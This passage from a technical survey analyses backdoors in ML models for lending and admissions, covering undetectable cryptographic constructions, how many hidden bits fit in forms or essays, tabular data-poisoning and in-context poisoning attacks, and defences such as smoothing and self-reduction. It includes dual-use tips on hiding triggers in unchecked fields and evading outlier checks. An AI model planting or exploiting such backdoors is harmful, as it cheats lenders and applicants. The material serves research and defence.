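The hardness of lattice problems limits what outsiders can do. If someone finds two inputs that the model maps close together, their difference is a whole-number vector that $A$ compresses strongly, because $g$ can't have done much of the shrinking. Finding such a vector for a random Gaussian matrix is at least as hard as worst-case lattice problems. That result is about honest matrices, but it carries over to backdoored ones because an attacker who succeeded against 10% of backdoored matrices would also succeed against roughly 1% of honest ones, still too often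 if those lattice problems are hard. The third constraint is essential because, with inputs of unlimited precision, anyone could solve $Az = 0$ by ordinary linear algebra.

Leaving out constants and a factor that grows very slowly, the strength is at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

It grows exponentially with the compression ratio $n/m$. In the example it is $2^{16}/196$, or about 330, before the factor $\alpha/\beta$ for the later layers. Reducing $m$ from 49 to 28 would raise it to 1.8 million.

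The factor for the later layers can be severe because a leaky ReLU with the usual slope of 0.01 may shrink a distance a hundredfold, and the proof has to allow for this at every layer. The table assumes the best case, in which the weight matrices after the first layer don't distort distances.

| Inputs $n$ | First-layer outputs $m$ | Layers | $\sqrt{m/n}$ | Strength before the loss | Strength after it |
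|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 49 | 1 | 0.25 | 330 | 3.3 |
| 784 | 49 | 2 | 0.25 | 330 | 0.03 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 8 | 0.125 | $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | 13 million |

The guarantee is already vacuous at two layers with 784 inputs, but it is still meaningful at ten layers with 10,000 inputs and heavy compression. These are lower bounds, and a real network may shrink distances far less than in the worst case. A trainer could also choose a gentler slope.

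The second constraint excludes ordinary classifiers, such as a bank's model, which has to end in a single score. No later layer may reduce the first layer's 49 numbers to fewer, since that would map some distant points to the same place. The key would still work on a bank's model, because nearly identical numbers in the middle give nearly identical scores at the end. But the key would no longer be exclusive, since anyone can find two different applicants with the same score.

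### Tests on pictures of clothing

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale 28-by-28-pixel pictures of ten types of clothing. Because a ten-way classifier would break the second constraint, they trained an embedding model, which turns each picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. An extra term in training discouraged the layers after the first from distorting distances.

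A simple linear classifier working on these lists was right on about 89% of test pictures, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints still allow a network to learn something useful. To make the alteration larger, the team added a multiple of $z$ to the pictures. They first made the pictures greyer to keep every pixel between black and white, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, the model placed a picture of an ankle boot much closer to its altered version than to another ankle boot. They report that with suitable settings the distance can be orders of magnitude smaller.

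The theorem doesn't cover this network. Its first layer has 256 outputs, so $n/m$ is only about 3, and the formula gives a strength of about 0.02 even before the loss in later layers. To get such close matches, the team had to make $\kappa$ far smaller than the proof permits. Almost no honestly generated matrix of this shape would compress any vector so strongly, so an auditor who found the key would have evidence of tampering.

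The same is true of their tests on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The key shrank the output to between $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ and $3.3 \times 10^{-10}$, while the best of three search algorithms reached only 0.03 to 0.13. Bogdanov and colleagues estimate the strength at roughly a billion, although these figures give a few hundred million. They think it is plausible that no efficient test can detect such extreme keys, but they haven't proved it.

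They also checked whether the numbers in each row of one backdoored matrix looked Gaussian, and found no sign that they didn't. For convenience, they had chosen a key made entirely of ones, which forces each row to add up to almost exactly zero. The test could not detect this because it measures only the shape of a distribution and ignores its average. With a random key, the row sums would not reveal the backdoor.

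### Distant inputs that look alike

Unlike the other backdoors, this one lets the key holder alter an input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same. Shifting an application by $z$ barely changes its score, so this backdoor doesn't meet the flip condition, and Snoogle could not sell it to refused applicants.

This backdoor could do more harm in systems that compare embeddings to decide whether two things match. Adding a multiple of $z$ to an input also barely changes the first layer's output, so the key holder can take a picture on a blocklist and add so much of the pattern that a person would no longer recognise it. The system would still report a match, and someone could be accused of having a banned picture because of a file that looks like noise. A system that raises an alarm when a new picture differs from a stored one would miss a change along $z$.

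The key holder's control is narrow, however. The pattern is random and fixed before training, so they can't use it to add a particular object to a picture or remove one. Small amounts of the pattern look like speckle, which a model should usually ignore.

The mechanism may be more useful to an honest trainer, who can use the key to prove ownership, as mentioned earlier, by producing an input that gives almost the same output as all zeros. But the theorem guarantees this proof only for the model as delivered, and a thief may modify it. In the example, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the first layer's weights would move the output for $z$ by about 20, which is more than a one-step change to a single pixel moves it. The first layer's output on ordinary pictures would change by only about a tenth, and the thief could retrain the later layers to compensate.

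## How a backdoor would work on loan and admissions applications

The backdoor constructions that are proven undetectable need inputs with many coordinates that someone can change freely. A picture has thousands of these, but a loan application has only a few dozen fields, and the lender checks many of them against identity papers, payslips and credit reports. Whether Snoogle could sell approvals depends on how much information it can hide in the fields the lender doesn't check.

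### How much a loan form can hide

Suppose a form has 20 fields nobody checks closely, such as the requested amount and the estimated monthly spending on food, and an applicant can change the last four binary digits of each without attracting attention. For a loan of $15,000, changing those digits gives an amount between $14,992 and $15,007. Across all 20 fields, the form has room for $20 \times 4 = 80$ hidden bits.

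This estimate is generous, because few forms have 20 such fields. A change of 15 would be obvious in the number of dependants, and a yes-or-no answer has no low-order digits. The lender's software may also round amounts or sort them into bands before passing them to the model, which erases the hidden digits.

Even so, 80 bits are too few for a signature. An Ed25519 signature is 512 bits long, and a signature in BLS, one of the most compact schemes in wide use, is 384. To fit 512 bits into 20 fields, each field would have to hold 26 bits, which for a dollar amount means a range of $67 million. Storing one bit in the sign of each field, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, would take more than 512 fields.

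This rules out the non-replicable, signature-based backdoor on short forms, as well as the obfuscated version, which hides a seed of, say, 128 bits next to the signature.

### What fits into 80 bits

A secret checksum needs much less room. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest 2,048 bits for theirs, but Snoogle can choose a shorter one. With 40 bits, two in each of the 20 fields, no field has to change by more than three units. An application passes the check by accident with probability $2^{-40}$. This holds even though people like round numbers, because the probability comes from choosing the secret at random. A bank that handles ten million applications a year would see one accidental activation about every 110,000 years on average.

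With only 40 bits, an auditor who has a copy of the model and can run it a million times a second would set off the backdoor with random queries after about 13 days on average. With all 80 bits, the same search would take 38 billion years.

The checksum still has two weaknesses. Anyone who reads the model finds the secret, and with one bit per comparison, every customer receives the same hidden digits and can pass them on to a friend. Snoogle can fix the second weakness with a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from a secret key and the rest of the form, so that each application needs its own tag. Unlike a signature scheme, a MAC uses the same key to make and check tags, so the key has to be inside the model.

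A backdoor that uses a MAC does not meet the formal definition of non-replicable, because the attacker in that definition has the model and could extract the key. But Snoogle's customers see only their own forms, so a MAC is enough to stop them from replicating the backdoor. It is also enough against the bank if Snoogle runs the model on its own servers and returns only the decisions. On a short form, the backdoor's secrecy depends mainly on whether the bank can read the model.

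### A fixed shift on a form with 64 fields

The white-box backdoor for random Fourier features doesn't need space in the input for a tag, but its key is a fixed list of numbers to add to the input. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* notes that this assumes continuous inputs whose altered values still make sense. Many loan fields don't meet this condition. For example, adding 1.7 to a yes-or-no answer about home ownership is meaningless, and an applicant with no debts can't use a key that subtracts from existing debts.

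The shift is also large. In the paper's main test, the key changes ten of 64 fields by about two units each. If the client has scaled every field to a standard deviation of 1, an applicant with an average income would have to claim one that only about 2% of applicants exceed, and give equally extreme values in nine other fields. The real shift would be larger, because this kind of model can learn only from cases within about half a unit of each other. With 64 unrelated fields, two typical applicants are about 11 standard deviations apart, so the client would have to shrink the data roughly twentyfold. The key would then move each of the ten fields by about 40 standard deviations.

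Snoogle also has to place the key in fields that the customer can change. If it picks ten of the 64 positions at random, the chance that all ten are among the 20 fields the customer can change is about one in 820,000. Snoogle can deliberately choose all ten from those 20, but an auditor who suspects this has only 184,756 sets of positions to try instead of 151 billion.

The white-box guarantee is of little practical use to Snoogle on an ordinary loan form, because a form with 64 fields has at most 64 dimensions. Collins and colleagues compare the problem with factoring, which is hard in general but easy for small numbers.

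### Essays, scans and raw records

An admissions file has much more room, because it usually includes essays and uploaded documents. A loan record also has much more room if the attacker can write numbers directly into the lender's database. The table gives rough estimates.

| Input | Where the bits go | Hidden bits | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan form | Last four binary digits of 20 fields | 80 | A checksum or a short MAC |
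| Loan record in a database | Last 30 binary digits of 20 numbers stored in 64 bits | 600 | One Ed25519 signature |
| Essay of 650 words | A choice between two synonyms for every fifth word | 130 | A 128-bit MAC |
| Scanned page, 300 dots per inch, greyscale | Last bit of each pixel | 8.4 million | About 16,000 Ed25519 signatures |

The database row relies on how computers store numbers. A 64-bit number has far more precision than a dollar amount needs, and for $15,000 the last 30 binary digits add up to less than a cent. However, many models use 32-bit numbers, and converting to that format would destroy the hidden digits.

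The other rows also assume that the model receives the data unchanged. If the university first converts scans to plain text, the pixels never reach the model, and saving a scan as an ordinary JPEG scrambles the last bits of its pixel values. Software that corrects spacing and spelling would leave the choice of synonyms intact. An essay is therefore a more reliable hiding place than one would expect from its 130 bits.

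The applicant controls the wording of an essay completely, and no document exists to check it against. If the school sends the transcript directly to the university, the applicant could activate a backdoor only through other parts of the file or with help from someone at the school.

### Experiments on tables of records

An attacker who doesn't need a proof that the backdoor is undetectable can more easily poison the training data. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of this approach on four datasets, one of which has 589,000 loan records with 68 fields. The attack, Tabdoor, targets neural networks designed for tables.

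In the simplest version, the attacker changes one field in some of the training records to a value 10% beyond its normal range and gives those records the label the attacker wants. A range check would catch this. In a stealthier version, the attacker sets three important fields to their most common values, in a combination that no clean record has. Poisoning at most 3% of the records was enough for the trigger to work almost every time in most tests, and accuracy on ordinary records hardly changed. On the loan data, models trained without poisoned records were right only 66% to 67% of the time, so a lender would have seen many errors even without a backdoor.

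The attacker's choice of field mattered little. With out-of-range values and 3% poisoning, even the least effective field gave nearly complete success in all but one case. On the loan data, the attack often worked better on two of the three networks when the trigger was in an unimportant field than when it was in an important one. An attacker can therefore target a lender through a field that nobody checks.

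Pleiter and colleagues note that financial firms often prefer decision trees to neural networks because regulators require explanations. This preference doesn't protect firms from the attack, which also worked, including on the loan records, against XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees.

These results don't hold for every dataset. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) repeated the stealthier version of Tabdoor on US census records with 12 fields, where the model predicts income. That attack succeeded only 2% to 19% of the time, while the paper's own attack succeeded 93% to nearly 100% of the time. Both attacks poisoned 2% of the data.

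CatBack does better because it can also change categories, such as occupation, and because it computes the trigger instead of choosing it by hand:

1. Replace each category with a number based on how common it is.
2. Train a model on the converted data, and search for one list of changes that pushes records towards the target label while keeping them close to the most common values.
3. Add these changes to a small share of the records, keep every value within its normal range, and relabel the records.
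4. Convert the numbers back into categories and release the data.

The team then uploaded poisoned data to Google's AutoML service, which trains a model automatically. The trigger worked 98% of the time on the census records and 97% on records from a bank's marketing campaign. Google's service gave no warning. None of the team's five datasets contained loan decisions, but the census and marketing records mix numbers and categories, as a loan file does.

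Ordinary outlier checks also did poorly. In a set of 26,048 census records, 520 were poisoned. A method called Isolation Forest flagged 520 records as suspicious, but none of them was poisoned. Picking 520 records at random would have found about ten poisoned ones. Isolation Forest probably missed them because CatBack pulls poisoned records towards common values, which makes them look more normal than average. A second method, DBSCAN, found 94 of the 520 but also flagged more than 14,000 clean records.

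A trigger can pass such checks and still look odd to a loan officer, for instance when the income doesn't match the occupation. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), an insurance case study, deals with this by keeping the altered fields consistent with one another, so that no record becomes illegitimate. Pleiter et al. and Tajalli et al. both point out that researchers have no agreed measure of how noticeable a change to a table is. The theory measures changes by distance, but on a loan form a small change to a documented salary can be more noticeable than a large change to a spending estimate.

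These attacks were all shown by experiment, without proof that they are undetectable, and the defences tested so far have had mixed success against them. In Pleiter and colleagues' tests, the spectral detector usually separated poisoned records from clean ones until the researchers adapted the trigger to the detector. Another defence, which removes little-used units and then retrains the network, cut one trigger's success rate from 99.7% to 4.2%. It worked against CatBack on some networks but not on others. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that poisoning would generally not be undetectable in their sense, and these experiments don't contradict that.

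### Flipping one chosen decision

A newer type of model, the tabular foundation model, lets an attacker target one person. The developer trains the model once, mostly on artificial tables. The client then gives it a table of past cases and their outcomes, which the model uses to predict the outcome of a new case without further training. An attacker who can add rows to that table can influence the next decision.

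Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested the simplest such attack on two models, TabICL and TabPFN. The attacker copies the target's record, gives the copy the wrong outcome, and puts it in the table in place of a random row. One of the 30 datasets was about credit, with ten fields per record and 2,400 past cases in the table. The attack flipped the following shares of about 40 decisions that had been correct:

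| False copies among 2,400 cases | TabICL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 15% |
| 2 | 20% | 39% |
| 3 | 90% | 73% |
| 4 | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The attack was less effective on the credit data than on most of the other datasets. Averaged over all 30 datasets, a single copy flipped the decision in 53% of cases with TabICL and 65% with TabPFN. Decisions on other people barely changed, so a bank that monitors only overall accuracy would not notice the attack.

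Models that clients train themselves can also be vulnerable. One false copy in the training data flipped 98.7% of decisions by a random forest, another method based on decision trees. It flipped only 1.8% of decisions by logistic regression, the simple weighted formula behind many traditional scorecards. To attack a trained model, the attacker has to act before training and then wait. A foundation model that reads a live table responds immediately, and the attacker can delete the false row afterwards.

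Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, planted a reusable trigger in the same way. With ten poisoned rows among 2,000, the trigger worked 96% of the time on TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% on TabICL. The data described network traffic, and the trigger set some fields to ten standard deviations above the average, values that any lender's range check would reject. Attackers who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the table did not systematically lower accuracy.

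Neither attack involves a cryptographic key. Alparslan's is also easy to detect in its basic form. A check for exact duplicates of the new application before each decision found every false copy, and flagged only 2% of applications when there was no attack, but it would miss a near-copy.

### Who could gain, and who has to touch the file

A dishonest provider is the obvious beneficiary, but it depends on each customer to enter exactly the digits it supplies and sign the form. Any customer could later report or blackmail the provider, and on forms with a plain checksum could also resell the digits.

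An insider has more options. An engineer at Snoogle could plant the backdoor without the company's knowledge and sell approvals privately. A loan officer, a broker or a clerk who enters applications could add the digits without the applicant knowing. Such people can sometimes approve a loan themselves, but a backdoor keeps their name off the decision because the file shows that the model approved the loan. In Alparslan's scenario, the attack is easiest for someone who records past cases and also submits their own application.

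Getting a named person refused is harder, because the victim will not alter their own application. The attacker has to change it after the victim submits it and before the model reads it. They also need a backdoor that can turn an approval into a refusal, which the signature-based one can do but the one for random ReLU networks cannot. An attacker who puts false copies in a foundation model's table needs to know the victim's details but does not have to change the application.

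A trainer who knows the victim in advance could also make the model compare a hash of the applicant's name and date of birth with a stored value and refuse the application if they match. The victim would then trigger the refusal just by applying, without any altered digits in the application. But someone who can read the model and finds the stored value could identify the victim by hashing the name and date of birth of everyone on the bank's customer list. Many credit models also never receive the applicant's name, so they couldn't make this comparison.

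### What remains in the records

The undetectability proofs assume an auditor who examines the model but has never seen an input altered to trigger the backdoor. A bank that keeps its applications has every such input that anyone has used on it. If the model uses random Fourier features, the bank can look for the same offset in many unrelated applications.

The bank can see the offset only if it has the original values as well as the altered ones. It often has both for checked fields, because the payslip or credit report gives the true figure. If declared and documented values differ by the same unusual amount in many files, that amount is one coordinate of the key. A careful key holder would therefore alter only unchecked fields.

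A plain checksum leaves a different trace, because every activated form ends in the same binary digits in the same fields. The loan amounts also look odd, since most people ask for $15,000 and not $14,997. Using a MAC instead removes the repetition, but the amounts still look odd.

The bank can also round all the amounts in stored applications and run them through the model again. A model without a backdoor will change its decision on a few borderline applications. A clear approval that becomes a clear refusal when $14,997 is rounded to $15,000 is much harder to explain without a backdoor. In Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based construction, an activated application gets the highest possible score, which would stand out if the applicant had poor credit. Snoogle could avoid this by having the override return an ordinary passing score.

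Unpaid loans are another clue. Suppose that 3% of approved borrowers normally default, and that Snoogle's customers, whom a model without the backdoor would have refused, default 30% of the time. If they make up 1,000 of 100,000 borrowers, the overall rate rises to 3.27%. That is about five standard errors above normal, so the bank would notice, but it might well blame the economy. A university has no equally clear signal, because weak grades can have many causes.

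An attacker can delete the false copy from a foundation model's table after it has influenced a decision. Nobody can then reconstruct the decision unless the rows behind it were logged, so Alparslan recommends logging them for each decision. A log might also discourage insiders who know about it.

### How far lenders and universities depend on outsiders

Lenders depend on outside models even when they don't order one from a company like Snoogle. In the United States, they routinely buy credit scores from FICO or VantageScore and see only the score, not the model's internals. In this black-box setting, even a simple backdoor is hard to find. But the scores come from credit bureau records, which applicants don't write themselves. To activate a backdoor, a key holder would need help from a company that reports to the bureaus, or would have to adjust the payments and balances that the applicant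 controls.

Lenders that build their own models often train them on rented services. Tajalli and colleagues call Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's services the top three and say they are used by "almost every company in the market". That is surely an exaggeration, and it doesn't show how many loan decisions depend on these services. The team's experiment also shows a different risk from the one Snoogle poses, since Google's service was honest and the poisoned data came from the customer's side.

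According to Alparslan, some data platforms now let clients run foundation models directly on a table in the database. One developer trains the model for all of its clients, so a backdoor planted during training could reach many lenders at once. Neither Alparslan nor Nassiri and colleagues tested this, because both assumed the developer was honest.

Universities commonly buy the software that collects and sorts applications. This gives a vendor access to the files, but a backdoor is possible only if a model also scores or ranks applicants. Where people read the essays and make the decision, a manipulated score can influence their decision but can't guarantee admission.

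No one is publicly known to have planted or used such a backdoor in a lender's or university's model. IAS described the threat as "still theoretical" in 2022, and the attacks since then have been researchers' experiments. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no such backdoors exist, because a bank that doesn't compare its stored applications would be unlikely to notice one. Still, a dishonest provider has simpler ways to cheat a lender, and on a short loan form the cryptographic backdoors would give the provider less protection than their proofs suggest.

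## Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A bank that can't tell whether its model has a backdoor can still treat the model as if it had one. The researcher Or Zamir compared this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The bank can train the model further, or leave the model unchanged and change how it uses the model to compute each decision.

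### Further training

Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rebuild any network so that all these gradients are zero. The new network gives the same answers, is about three times as large and has one more layer:

1. Put three copies of the original network side by side, all reading the same input.
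2. Add an output unit that approves when $v_1 + v_2 + v_3 \ge \tfrac32$, where $v_j$ is the answer of copy $j$, either 0 or 1.

Changing one weight in a copy alters at most that copy's answer, and the other two still form a majority. The output unit also tolerates small changes, because its threshold can be anywhere between 0 and 3. A small change to any single weight therefore doesn't affect the network's answer, so gradient descent leaves the whole network unchanged, including any backdoor.

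The theorem is weaker than it sounds. The vote requires outputs of exactly 0 or 1, so each copy has to end in a threshold unit. Even a single such network has zero gradients almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a weight alters the output only when the input is exactly on the boundary. Adding the copies makes the gradients zero for those rare inputs too, and keeps the output the same even when one weight changes a lot.

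A client would also notice if ten passes of training left every weight unchanged. The client could then delete the vote, keep one copy, replace its final threshold with a smooth function and train the resulting network. The proof is based on changing one weight at a time, so it doesn't cover pruning, or noise added to all the weights, which can alter two copies' answers at once.

The theorem also does not hold for every loss function, although the paper claims it does. The proof assumes that the loss depends on the weights only through the network's answers. Weight decay, a common addition that penalises large weights, breaks this assumption. It shrinks the three coefficients in the output unit. Many training programs do not apply it to the threshold, and in that case the sum can no longer reach $\tfrac32$ once the coefficients fall below ½, so the network refuses everyone.

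Goldwasser and colleagues have a better argument that the signature-based backdoor survives further training. The client's training data contain no valid signatures, so the verification branch always outputs "invalid", and if it ends in a ReLU or threshold unit, its gradients are zero. Training then changes the classifier but not the branch. They leave open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can survive training of all the layers. In the experiments on image networks, further training removed some backdoors and barely weakened others.

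The bank could instead use its own random numbers to train a new network on the old network's answers to ordinary applications. Those applications would almost certainly include no activated input, so the new network would have no examples of the override to learn from. But the bank would then be doing much of the work it hired Snoogle to do.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Smoothing works on a model $h$ whose scores lie between $-1$ and 1. The client replaces each score with the average over many noisy copies of the input:

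$$\tilde h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[h(x+t)].$$

Goldwasser and colleagues state two guarantees for inputs with $d$ coordinates:

$$|\tilde h(x) - \tilde h(y)| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|, \qquad \ell_1(\tilde h, f^*) \le \ell_1(h, f^*) + 2L\sigma\sqrt d.$$

The first guarantee limits how far a change from $x$ to $y$ can move the score, and it holds for any $h$, even a malicious one. The second limits the loss of accuracy. Here $f^*$ is the true score, $\ell_1$ is the average absolute error, and $L$ is the most that the true score can change per unit of distance. The second guarantee also assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over some region $U$.

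The first guarantee holds because the noisy copies of $x$ and $y$ form two overlapping bell curves. The more they overlap, the closer the two averages must be. The printed proof has an error in the overlap calculation, where the cross term $2\langle u, x-y\rangle$ is missing from the expansion of $\|u+x-y\|^2$. The claim is still true, and the standard formula for two shifted Gaussians gives a better constant, $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ instead of $e\sqrt2 \approx 3.84$.

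The second guarantee also needs a repair. The proof sets both the model and the truth to zero outside $U$, which is valid only if the true score falls to zero at the edge of $U$. If the true score is 1 for everyone, $L$ is 0 and so is the bound on added error, but near the edge some noisy inputs land outside $U$ and pull the average below 1. If each field has a minimum and a maximum, the client can reflect out-of-range values back into the range. The proof then works, and the added error is at most $L\sigma\sqrt d$, half the printed bound.

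For an input with 100 fields, a backdoor that shifts it by a distance of 1, and a client who tolerates a change of 0.25 in the score, the better constant gives $\sigma = 0.80/0.25 \approx 3.2$. The printed bound on the added error is then $2L \times 3.2 \times 10 = 64L$. If the client has scaled every field to a standard deviation of 1 and the fields are unrelated, two typical applicants are about 14 apart. For their true scores to differ by the full range of 2, $L$ must be at least 0.14, which makes the bound about 9. No error can exceed 2, so the guarantee is empty, even if the bound is halved. The noise has a typical length of 32, more than twice the distance between two applicants, so it drowns out the application.

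Smoothing works much better against a trigger hidden in the digits of a loan form. Suppose Snoogle changes 20 amounts by $15 each, and the amounts have a standard deviation of $10,000. Measured in standard deviations, the shift is only 0.0067 long, so $\sigma = 0.021$ is enough. This adds noise of about $210 to each amount, and the printed bound on the added error is 0.06. Rounding the amounts would add less error, but it lacks the general guarantee.

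The client has to estimate the average by running the model many times. Estimating it to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 runs, and estimating it to within 0.01 with the same confidence takes about 106,000. These numbers don't depend on how many fields the form has.

A bank that needs a yes or a no can take the majority decision over the noisy copies. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, give the standard guarantee for this, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies gets the majority decision, no change shorter than

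$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can overturn it, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. With $\sigma = 0.021$, an applicant approved in 90% of copies is safe against changes of up to 0.027, four times the shift in the example. At 51% the safe distance is only 0.0005, so borderline applicants get almost no protection.

The client can choose $\sigma$ by experiment, raising it until accuracy on held-out cases drops too far. This is safe because the robustness guarantee needs no assumption about the data. But a trainer who knows or guesses $\sigma$ can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest protecting the signature with an error-correcting code. Suppose each bit of a signature is the sign of a coordinate that lies $\sigma/2$ from zero. Noise flips about 31% of these signs. If the trainer repeats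 each bit in 101 coordinates and the model takes a majority vote, more than 95% of noisy copies still contain the complete 512-bit signature. The signature must also cover a coarse version of the application, because the noise alters the message too. All this takes about 52,000 coordinates, which is possible in a photograph but not in a loan form.

The backdoor for random Fourier features does not need this adaptation. Its key $k$ reverses the decision on nearly every input, including the noisy copies, so $\tilde h(x+k) \approx -\tilde h(x)$ whatever $\sigma$ is. More noise pushes both scores towards zero, which ruins the model without removing the backdoor.

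Smoothing also fails if the trainer has corrupted the classifier's answers for a whole neighbourhood of similar inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority whose fraud detector contains a secret blacklist. The trainer can make the detector flag every filing that resembles a disfavoured person's. Such filings are so rare that overall accuracy hardly changes, but all the noisy copies of that person's filing get the wrong answer too.

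### Working out an answer from random inputs

To avoid neighbourhoods of inputs where a backdoor has corrupted the model's outputs, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues query the model on random inputs elsewhere. They use random self-reduction, a technique from the 1980s for getting a reliable answer from a program that is wrong on a few unknown inputs.

Suppose that the correct score is $f(x_1,x_2) = 3x_1 + 5x_2$, calculated modulo 101, so that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. For the input $(10, 7)$ the correct score is 65, but the trainer has made the model return 0. The client splits the input into two random parts:

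1. Draw a random pair $r$, say $(40, 20)$. The model returns $120 + 100 = 220$, which leaves 18.
2. Subtract $r$ from the input. The result is $(-30, -13)$, or $(71, 88)$ modulo 101. The model returns $213 + 440 = 653$, which leaves 47.
3. Add the two scores: $18 + 47 = 65$.

Each part on its own is a uniformly random input, so a model that errs on 1% of inputs gets both parts right at least 98% of the time, whichever input the trainer has corrupted. If the client repeats this 15 times and takes the most common result, the chance of a wrong answer is below one in a billion.

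This split doesn't work for real numbers in a limited range, because the difference $x-r$ may fall outside the range and its distribution depends on $x$, which the attacker may have chosen. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead draw two points on a random line through $x$, so that each point alone is uniformly distributed over the permitted region. The client gets the model's scores at both points and extends a straight line through the scores back to $x$. It repeats this many times and takes the median of the results.

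The points must be distributed in proportion to volume, not spread evenly along the line. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions and $x$ is at the centre. A point should then fall within distance $r$ of the centre with probability $r^{100}$, which puts nearly all points close to the surface. If the points were spread evenly, half would lie within ½ of the centre. That inner ball has only $2^{-100}$ of the volume, so a trainer could corrupt all of it without measurably lowering accuracy.

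This makes the extension back to $x$ imprecise. Suppose the points lie 0.98 and 0.995 from $x$, with true scores of 0.596 and 0.599. The line through them gives the correct score of 0.4 at $x$. If the model's second score is too high by 0.001, the line gives 0.335, an error 65 times larger. The error can grow in proportion to the number of fields $n$.

The paper covers the following kinds of ground truth. In the first two rows, $\delta$ is the precision the client wants in the corrected score.

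| True scores are close to | What the client does | Accuracy the model must already have |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of $n$ fields | Extends a line from two points | Within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs |
| A polynomial of degree $k$ in $n$ fields | Fits a curve through $k+1$ points on a line | Within $\delta/O(nk^2)^k$ on most inputs |
| A $\tau$-heavy function of yes-or-no fields | Finds the large coefficients and re-estimates them | Mean squared error of order $\tau^2$ |

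The methods in the first two rows are local, meaning they correct one answer at a time. They need no labelled data, and the number of queries to the model doesn't grow with $n$.

The method in the last row is global, because it produces a whole new model. If yes/no fields are coded as $1$ and $-1$, every function of them is a weighted sum of products of fields. A function is $\tau$-heavy if each non-zero weight is at least $\tau$ in size. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm queries the suspect model to find which products have large weights. A trainer who moved one of these weights by $\tau/2$ would add at least $\tau^2/4$ to the mean squared error, so in an accurate model they all stay large enough to find. The client then estimates the weights from its own data and discards the suspect model.

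Using the suspect model as a guide can save the client a great deal of work. Suppose a rule depends on six of 64 yes-or-no fields, and the client doesn't know which six. There are about 75 million possible sets, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such rules from examples alone as both numbers grow. With the suspect model, the client can find the rule in polynomial time.

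The security definition requires the corrected model to have essentially the same distribution whichever accurate model the trainer supplied. The distribution can depend on the data but not on the trainer's choices, so a backdoor cannot survive the correction. This holds almost exactly for the last row. For the first two, the corrected score only has to be within $\delta$ of an ideal score, and in the basic linear method the trainer can still choose where in that margin it falls. An applicant whose ideal score is within $\delta$ of the cut-off is therefore not protected.

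In an improved linear method, the client compares the model with some labelled cases, estimates any systematic bias that the trainer could have introduced, and subtracts it. This requires the noise in the true labels to be benign. For $n$ fields, the error grows by a factor of about $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$, so for 100 fields the factor is about 63 instead of 100.

The client can check the model's accuracy on a few labelled cases, but it must assume that the true relationship between inputs and outcomes has the right form. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. Their own assumptions are hard to meet in lending. The inputs must be uniformly distributed, so yes-or-no fields must behave like independent coin tosses, but real fields such as home ownership and age are related. Repayment is also partly unpredictable, so even the best model will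 make errors. If 5% of outcomes differ at random from what the application indicates, no model's mean squared error can fall below 0.19 on the $\pm1$ scale, but in the example with 64 fields, where $\tau$ is 1/32, the permitted error is only of the order of 0.001.

These techniques also offer little benefit for linear scores, because a bank with 100 fields and a few thousand past loans can fit its own linear model on a laptop. The paper calls its results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. For admissions essays, the techniques have no established starting point. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way.

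### Checking one input at a time

The client could also leave the model as it is and examine each application before accepting the decision. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible, using a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and a clean function $f$ from a known class $\mathcal F$.
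2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a new random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each half the time, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on as many inputs from $\mathcal D$ as needed. If a single defender strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, the class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$.

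The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of the clean and backdoored functions. For example, if each function in the class refuses exactly one applicant, an attacker who knew $x^*$ from the start could make $f$ refuse $x^*$ and $f^*$ refuse some other random applicant. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function that refuses one random applicant, together with a second, unrelated applicant, and could only guess which function it was.

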